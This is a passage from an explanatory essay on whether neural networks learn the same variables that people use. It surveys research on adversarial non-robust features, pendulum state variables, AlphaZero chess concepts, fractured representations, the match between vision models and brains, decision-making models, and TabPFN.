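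A pattern can be both faint and highly predictive because a picture contains so many numbers, 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Suppose each number is shifted by 0.05 in a fixed direction if the picture shows a cat, up for some numbers and down for others, and by the same amount in the opposite direction if it shows a dog. Suppose also that the numbers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the animal from any one number is right only 52% of the time, but adding up all the numbers, with the appropriate signs, gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. If somebody then shifts every number by 0.1 toward the other animal, the same sum gives the wrong answer 99.7% of the time. Real pixels are not independent, so the effect in photographs is less extreme.

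Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful but non-robust feature. In their view, a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Unlike the road behind the boat, useful non-robust features keep working on new photographs, as long as nobody tampers with the pixels.

Separately trained networks can also converge on the same variables, even ones that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed version of the training set with one network and used it to train five networks of other designs. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This convergence is another reason not to treat agreement between networks as agreement with us.

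Later work disputes how general this explanation is. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool only one network and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such examples could exist alongside those that exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further, comparing training methods to challenge the idea that non-robust features are real features of the data.

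People may also be able to perceive these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with a network's labels for two types of adversarial image at rates well above chance. It also considers whether the features are aspects of the objective world or artefacts. A faint pattern in cat photographs might come from the fine structure of fur, or it might come from how cameras and image files record the fur, in which case the network has learned something true about photographs but not about cats.

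### State variables from video

Physics has clearer examples of valid but unfamiliar variables, because we know how many variables a correct description needs. A double pendulum, one arm hanging from the end of another, needs four: the two arms' angles and the speeds at which they change. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find both the number of variables and the variables themselves from video alone. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire.

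Each video frame contained 49,152 numbers. The researchers trained a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing the information through a much shorter list of numbers. To estimate how many variables were needed to describe these lists, they treated each list as a point and counted how many other points lay near it. Doubling the distance within which points are counted gives about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface and sixteen times as many in four dimensions. The researchers rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and got the correct number for every system where it was known: two for a single pendulum, four for a double pendulum and six for a double pendulum with an elastic arm.

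*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) lists unrounded estimates from the same method of 3.52 for the double pendulum and 4.46 for the elastic double pendulum. Rounding helps the first estimate by bringing it to four, but the second would also round to four instead of six. A newer method in the same paper gives 4.02 and 6.00.

Chen and colleagues then trained another network to compress the list into exactly that many numbers, which they call neural state variables. These were good enough to reconstruct future frames, and they also helped with predicting far ahead. Networks using 64 or 8,192 internal numbers were better at predicting a single step, but when they predicted frame after frame, the pendulum soon blurred or disappeared. It stayed recognisable for longer when the predictions passed through only four numbers. With so few numbers, an error can put the pendulum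 in the wrong place but is less likely to produce something that isn't a pendulum. These results directly support the compression claim.

The network's four variables differed from the angles and speeds that textbooks use to describe a double pendulum. To recover those, Chen and colleagues had to train another nonlinear network on examples with known answers. Its typical error was about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two speeds. The four variables therefore contained most of the standard description, but in a scrambled form.

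Nothing in the task favoured the standard variables. Chen and colleagues point out that physicists could describe a single pendulum by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its angle and speed (though the energies leave out which side the arm is on and which way it is swinging). But some of the strangeness of the network's variables came from the training method. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that unconstrained neural state variables form a "highly disorganized" space, and that requiring them to change smoothly over time makes their behaviour much more orderly. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* reports that its variables are also continuous, while the earlier ones jump during a video. One of its two variables for the single pendulum closely follows the angle. Physicists share this inductive bias towards smooth change, and adding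 it brought the network's variables closer to theirs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People have refined their chess concepts for centuries, but programs now play much better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never trained on a human game, so it could not have inherited concepts from people, as a language model might. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that probes can read many human chess concepts from its network, which is some of the best evidence for the shared-variables claim.

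A network may match our variables more closely in some layers than in others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues think the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. Another possibility is that these layers simply discard information no longer needed to choose a move.

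In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, they compared the continuation the search ranked highest with several it ranked lower. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the top-ranked continuation scored higher at every step, preferring directions that involved few of the numbers.

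Many directions found this way would mean nothing beyond one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues collected other positions that met the same conditions and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version had to be one that at first rarely chose the same moves in those positions as the final version, a requirement that alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They kept a concept only if the training helped on further positions of the same kind. They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each direction from the network's representations of two sets of games, AlphaZero's own and those of grandmasters. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the better reconstruction.

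Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in an experiment. Each tried to find the best move in about a dozen puzzles, covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

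| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences so much that White could later give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, usually valued at six together. The grandmaster called another idea from the same concept "not natural", but improved from none out of four to two out of four on the concept's puzzles.

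Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd-looking moves, although players this strong do that anyway. The researchers compared the program's learning with training on random positions, but they made no similar comparison for the grandmasters, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. The concepts may also be less foreign than the novelty test suggests. The combination of provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen surprised the players, but both ideas are familiar. A concept that people can learn from a few examples was probably close to concepts they already had. The method keeps only concepts it can teach, so it would miss any that were further away.

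### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the examples so far, the networks found patterns that predict something, even if people wouldn't have chosen those patterns. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can also get every output right when its internal representations have no sensible organization.

Each of their networks draws a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and one can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose which ones to "breed". The site then randomly changed the chosen images' networks to produce the next set. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar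 and colleagues took a network of the same design, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce that skull. The two pictures look identical.

The evolved network forms symmetric patterns in its early layers and has separate neurons for parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network forms irregular patterns for twelve layers, and the left and right sides match only in the final output. The researchers call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of the skull, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be separate affect one another.

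They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink, and the picture is still of a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight just distorts the picture. A simpler drawing shows why this matters. We can draw the same curve with y = 1 − ax², where a = 1, or with y = 1 − ax² on the left and y = 1 − bx² on the right, where a and b are both 1. If we change a to 2, the first formula gives a narrower symmetric curve, while the second gives a lopsided one. If we fit each formula to only the left half of a new curve, the first also gives us the right half, but the second doesn't because the left half doesn't determine b.

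The trained network might still contain tidy features that are spread across many neurons, just as a rotation can hide a pair of abilities. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the features line up with neurons. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, and the trained one didn't.

The comparison favours the evolved network in other ways. People like symmetry, so those choosing the pictures selected for it, and it appeared in the skull's ancestry long before the skull did. The trained network had only one finished picture to copy, with no examples of skulls with open mouths, and nothing in its training rewarded a separate control for the mouth. In an earlier study, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it aimed directly at a target picture, so evolution itself was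 not the advantage. The advantage seems to come from the path a network takes to its solution.

Gradient descent can also find tidier solutions when training penalises untidy ones. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained one network alongside a second that learned to compress the first's internal activity, and penalised the first when that activity was hard to compress. On a picture of a butterfly, this produced visibly more regular internals. They also tried the penalty on division modulo 97, where small transformers memorise first and generalise later, as they do with modular addition. In a typical run without the penalty, the network fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. In the median runs, the penalty made generalisation about 12 times faster. Both experiments are small, but they suggest that the disorder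 ordinary training tends to produce can be avoided.

It is much less clear how far any of this applies to large models. Nobody can draw everything a language model does as one picture, so Kumar and colleagues look for inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Each test used only three attempts, and newer models have replaced all of these. Kumar and colleagues also cite research that found many local rules in Othello networks and in language models' arithmetic.

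Such failures tend to disappear as models grow, but the skull shows that networks can produce the same output in different ways. A larger model might have merged its separate procedures into one, as the small networks that learned modular addition eventually did, or it might have enough separate procedures to cover every case anyone tests. Its answers would look the same either way. Kumar and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis about large models, and they say some features of these models may already reduce the problem.

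### Several true descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns, from 1991, suggests that when a network predicts well with unfamiliar variables, its description and ours can both be true. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines a pattern in data as real if some finite description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. More than one description can pass this test. For example, recording a hundred positions of a planet in a plane takes 200 numbers. If we know how strongly its star pulls, four numbers in either Kepler's variables or Newton's are enough to give those positions and predict the next hundred. The pendulum's angles and speeds also pass, and so do Chen and colleagues' scrambled versions of them.

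On this view, Kaufmann can be right that good models map something real even if there is no single correct map. But Dennett's test is easy to pass. An elephant's skin texture and a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels both predict the label "elephant" far better than chance. If every real pattern counted as a faithful representation, the shared-variables claim would rule out very little.

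The usual reply is that some real patterns are better than others because they support more predictions and interventions. Giving a cat an elephant's skin doesn't turn it into an elephant, so a network that classifies animals by texture is wrong about the effect of changing the skin. Similarly, the two formulas for the curve give the same points until somebody changes a number. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations in these terms: two representations can be equivalent on everything observed so far and still give different predictions about interventions.

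Freeborn similarly treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system that has only memorised its data has none, and one whose compact internal model predicts correctly under a wide range of conditions has a great deal. He thinks most deep learning systems are in between. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that they track real regularities, but use variables that don't match the natural ones, and many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. This is consistent with much of the compression claim but conflicts with most of the shared-variables claim.

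The reply doesn't always favour the variables that people use, because the best description depends on which changes one expects. Shape is a better guide than texture to whether an animal is a cat, since a cat with dyed fur is still a cat. But a customs officer checking a shipment of cut leather for elephant hide should use texture, because the shape of each piece doesn't indicate which animal it came from.

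## Do models work better when their variables match ours?

If the tracking claim is right, networks should perform better as their variables get closer to the good human ones. Much of the evidence comes from vision, because psychologists and neuroscientists have long recorded how people and monkeys respond to pictures.

### Accurate image models and the primate brain

Soon after deep networks first did well at recognising objects, Yamins and colleagues found that the networks' internal numbers predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in the same task. A network trained only to classify objects matched these neurons better than one trained directly to predict their activity. For years, more accurate networks tended to match the neurons better, as the tracking claim predicts.

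Linsley, Feng and Serre report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that this trend has reversed. Researchers usually measure the match by fitting a linear map from a network's internal numbers to neurons' recorded responses to some pictures, then checking how well it predicts their responses to others. As accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, the best networks' match to the neurons improved until they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. As accuracy rose further, the match got worse.

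The same thing happened with recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of each picture. Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of networks with these recordings, and compared the networks' accuracy with that of five people who had labelled most of the same test pictures. About 30% of the networks (111) were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

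They also ran an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that identify the object, and compared those parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that best matched people captured about half of the variation in their choices, but the match fell sharply among more accurate networks. Some of these relied on backgrounds and watermarks.

A worse linear fit to neurons might mean only that newer networks store the same information in a less linear form. The watermarks are harder to explain this way because they are shortcuts, like the road behind the boat. These results therefore count against the tracking claim when success means accuracy on familiar kinds of photograph, but they are less informative about success on unusual pictures.

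### Training on human similarity judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) directly changed how closely models' representations match people's. They used data from people who had chosen the odd one out of three pictures, and adjusted a large vision model's representations with a linear map until its choices agreed with people's 61.7% of the time. The most any model could reach was about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used the adjusted model as a "teacher", applying it to a large number of new triplets and training other vision models to reproduce its similarities.

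Before this training, one standard network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. On new triplets drawn from very different categories, the models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%.

The models also became more useful. When they learned new categories from one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also performed better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

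This is the best evidence for the tracking claim in vision, because the researchers changed how well the model's variables matched ours and performance improved. But the teacher was itself a strong vision model, so some of the gain may come from copying it. People also wrote the labels, so when the right answer for a lizard is "animal", a network that groups lizards with animals already has part of the answer.

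Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found a less simple relationship. They began with a theorem about a teacher who can describe a new object only by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog than a chair?" The student interprets the answers using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer carries at most

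1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. If they agree on 90% of questions, this is 0.53 bits. It falls to 0.12 at 70% agreement and to nothing at 50%. At 10% agreement it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that it nearly always disagrees can reverse the answers. The theorem therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with learning from few examples worst in the middle.

They tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five models on unusual pictures:

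| Match with human similarity judgements | Photographs that fool most networks | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Black-and-white sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Nearest the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The same pattern appeared when models learned from a few examples. Those with the closest match did best, but those with the lowest match did better than those in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that a close match is often enough to produce these advantages but not necessary.

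The theorem may not be the right explanation for the curve. It puts the low point at 50% agreement, while the experiment used the average match of the 491 models, which may not be 50%. A network below 50% would reverse most human judgements, which would be very strange. Part of the left side of the curve may come from particular designs, since all the models in one family, BEiT, had a very low match and learned well from few examples. A model's distance from the average match, in either direction, predicted only about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures that people judged.

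A close match seems to help most when examples are few or pictures are unusual. Networks can also do well without one, and slightly improving a very poor match could make a network perform worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths limit their argument to tasks that people design or can easily solve. For protein folding, they say a network should match the laws that govern proteins rather than human intuitions about them.

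### Predicting risky choices

Human decisions offer a different test, because psychologists have a well-known theory whose variables we can compare with a network's. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. In this theory, losses weigh more than gains of the same size, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and people give too much weight to small probabilities. Suppose a coin toss wins you $100 or loses you $80. On average you would gain $10. But if losses count double and we ignore the theory's other effects, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 80 = −30, so you would refuse it.

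Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles in an experiment of about 13,000 problems and analysed 9,831 of them. They trained a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions. The most restricted one had to value a gamble by the formula

value = Σ u(xᵢ) pᵢ,

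where xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ is its probability, but it could learn any curve u. The next could also learn how people distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network could combine all the information about both gambles in any way. The table gives the share of new problems in which each model predicted the gamble that most people chose:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
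| Learned value curve | 81.41% |
| Learned value and probability curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of classic theories, chosen by looking at both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

The learned value curve flattened out for larger amounts and differed between losses and gains, as theorists had proposed. But Peterson and colleagues had built in most of this match with human science. They used a formula in which people assign a value to each payoff, so the network could discover only the shape of the curve.

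The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble by itself, so the network's advantage over existing theories came mostly from this change. *To predict human choice, consider the context*, a 2021 commentary on the study, also identifies this assumption as the key problem with popular theories.

The network had found a pattern that science lacked, but people could then describe much of it fairly compactly using concepts they already had. Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where the unrestricted network did better than classic theory, and used them to design the mixture in the table. The mixture has two value curves and two probability curves, which resemble those of classic theories, and it sets the weight on each curve using features of both gambles. If every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other, it predicts a fixed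 chance that people choose the worse one anyway. Some of those choices may be careless clicks. The mixture comes within a percentage point of the unrestricted network.

The human theories also predicted better than the networks when the researchers trained both on as few problems as earlier experiments had used. A prediction competition shows how much this can matter. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, gave competitors people's choices on 210 problems and asked them to predict choices on 60 new ones. They scored each model by how many people's choices one would have to observe to predict the next person equally well:

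| Entry | Rank out of 20 | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with features from a behavioural theory | 1 | 23.7 |
| Behavioural theory without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| Machine learning without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The top two entries were based on BEAST, a theory that assumes people respond to a gamble's average payoff and to how likely they are to regret choosing it. On choices made without feedback, the kind prospect theory was designed for, BEAST scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. When the researchers gave each theory's predictions to a standard learning program as an extra input, the scores rose to 16.8 and 7.6.

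Good human variables therefore helped a learner that hadn't found them in a small data set. They may also help with large data sets. In a later version of the study, Plonsky and colleagues report that a hybrid of BEAST and machine learning outperforms deep networks on them.

These results also show why the tracking claim must specify which human variables are involved. Prospect theory has dominated the field for decades, but a network that matched it exactly would have predicted these choices worse than one that departed from it. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* uses this research as an example of how a scientific community can keep its working assumptions even when other assumptions would predict better.

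### Tables drawn from random causes

Kaufmann's comment also cites TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, as evidence that "good old statistics has the same property" as language models. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on about 100 million artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). To make each table, a program generated a random network of causes and effects, sent random numbers through it, and recorded the values at a few points as columns, leaving the values at the other points hidden. TabPFN learned to predict missing entries in one column from the rest of the table.

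It can then fill in the missing answers in a real table without further training. When the task was to sort cases into categories, using tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

TabPFN's success supports a modest version of Kaufmann's view, because a model trained only on artificial tables would not predict real ones so well unless the two shared some useful structure. But the designers chose to generate the artificial tables from hidden causes, and TabPFN's success doesn't show that it identifies the causes behind a particular real table. In theory, it learns to average over all the processes that could have produced the table, weighted by their probability, and it can do this well without identifying the right one.

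In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) compared four tabular foundation models with six other methods, including linear regression and decision trees, on data generated from 316 physics equations. The newest version, TabPFN-3, generally made the best predictions, even after the researchers had tuned the other methods. The researchers found no physical laws in the training data of the two models trained on real tables, and no sign that these models had an advantage on tables they had seen before.

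The models did much worse at continuing a pattern. Tenachi and colleagues gave them 200 exact measurements of an oscillation that gradually dies away, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. All four fitted the oscillation where they had data, but their predictions flattened out within about half a cycle after the data ended. A physicist could estimate the frequency and the rate of decay and use them to continue the curve indefinitely.

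Tenachi and colleagues also checked whether the models made use of physical units, which can reduce the number of variables in a problem. For example, a pendulum's period might depend on its length, its mass and the strength of gravity. Length is in metres, mass in kilograms and gravity in metres per second squared. The only way to combine these into a number of seconds is

period = constant × √(length / gravity).

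Mass drops out, and only the constant is left to find. The model's errors depended on how many columns the table had. If the model exploited this kind of reduction, its errors should instead depend on how many variables remain afterward.

The models received numbers without units, so they would have had to infer the structure from the data. The test measured only their errors, not their internal numbers. Still, the best predictors of this physical data showed no sign of using a simplification that physicists rely on. They succeeded without matching our variables as long as the new cases resembled the known ones. The same was true of the orbit network that was given a hundred past positions, and of the weather network that forecast ordinary days well without having learned how the strongest storms behave.

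Causal structure matters more when TabPFN generates new tables. It produces one column at a time, predicting each from the earlier ones. In *Improving TabPFN’s Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) found that this method goes wrong when the order of the columns conflicts with the order of causes and effects.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into models helps only at first. In his view, progress then slows, and general methods that can use more computing power overtake this approach. If models work better when their variables match ours, engineers might expect building our variables in to bring more lasting gains.

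Sutton gives examples from several fields. Researchers spent years encoding human understanding of chess and Go into their programs, but programs that relied on large-scale search beat them. Early speech recognition systems used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, but statistical methods did better. In vision, networks that learn from examples replaced programs that searched for edges and simple solid shapes.

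One reading of this history is that large networks find the human concepts anyway, so building them in wastes effort. AlphaZero supports this, because probes found many human chess concepts in its network, which had never trained on a human game. On this reading, the bitter lesson is that networks should discover the concepts instead of having people build them in, and Kaufmann could accept it entirely. Sutton wrote that we want systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

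The other reading is that, with scale, models find better concepts than ours, and that our concepts hinder them. The ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are an example. DeLong leans towards this reading in his 2025 commentary on the essay, writing that general methods find approaches that "premature commitments" to human ways of thinking had ruled out. If this reading is right, better performance should eventually stop bringing a closer match with human variables, as happened in the comparison with monkey neurons.

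Sutton's own explanation doesn't fully fit either reading. He thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and warns against looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. That is almost the opposite of Kaufmann's premise that a few dimensions are enough. Computing power can also sometimes make up for a poor representation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won mainly by examining an enormous number of positions, and it didn't need to discover good variables.

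The bitter lesson has exceptions. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still have some built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same operation to every part of a picture. TabPFN learns its own method of prediction, but people chose to generate its training tables from networks of causes. In the decision competition, built-in theory was a large advantage because data were scarce. DeLong asks which problems the lesson covers, and the evidence so far suggests that detailed human variables are most useful where data are limited or new cases differ from old ones, and that their advantage tends to shrink as relevant data accumulate.

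### When there is no theory to match

Models sometimes succeed at tasks for which science has no good theory. Centaur is a language model trained further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), it predicts new participants' choices better than existing theories do. The training that improved its predictions also made its internal representations more similar to human brain activity.

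But nobody can extract a theory of decision-making from Centaur. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and say that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". When the researchers hid what the participant had seen and what feedback they had received, the models lost about 76% of what they had learned, so they were not just continuing patterns in the participant's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet suggest using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a theory could improve.

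Peterson and colleagues used their unrestricted network in much this way, and the gap led them to a better theory. In such cases, people find the variables only after they have built the network. This is a weakness in the tracking claim, because a critic can't refute it by pointing out that no current theory matches the network when somebody might still find one that does.

Face recognition is a harder case because there is no accepted set of human variables to compare the model's variables with. People recognise a friend immediately but can't list the measurements that distinguish that friend from other people, and science has no short formula for a person's identity. FaceNet represents each face with 128 numbers, which fits the compression claim but doesn't show whether those numbers match human variables.

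Researchers could instead test the match with human perception by asking people which faces look alike and comparing their answers with the network's similarity scores. But if the network is better than people at telling strangers apart, human judgements are no longer a good standard, because a lower match might mean that the network has better variables.

Researchers could also test this with computer-generated faces made from known values for skull shape, skin colour, head angle and lighting. They could check which networks represent these variables, change the corresponding internal numbers, and see whether networks with a closer match recognise people better in unfamiliar conditions.

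To test this, researchers would have to choose the variables carefully. Any network that recognises the same person in bright and dim light must somehow separate identity from brightness, so we would learn little from finding that separation in a successful network. Jaw width would be more informative, because a network could identify people without representing it separately.

Researchers can therefore test the tracking claim on faces, but only if they decide in advance which variables would count as a match.
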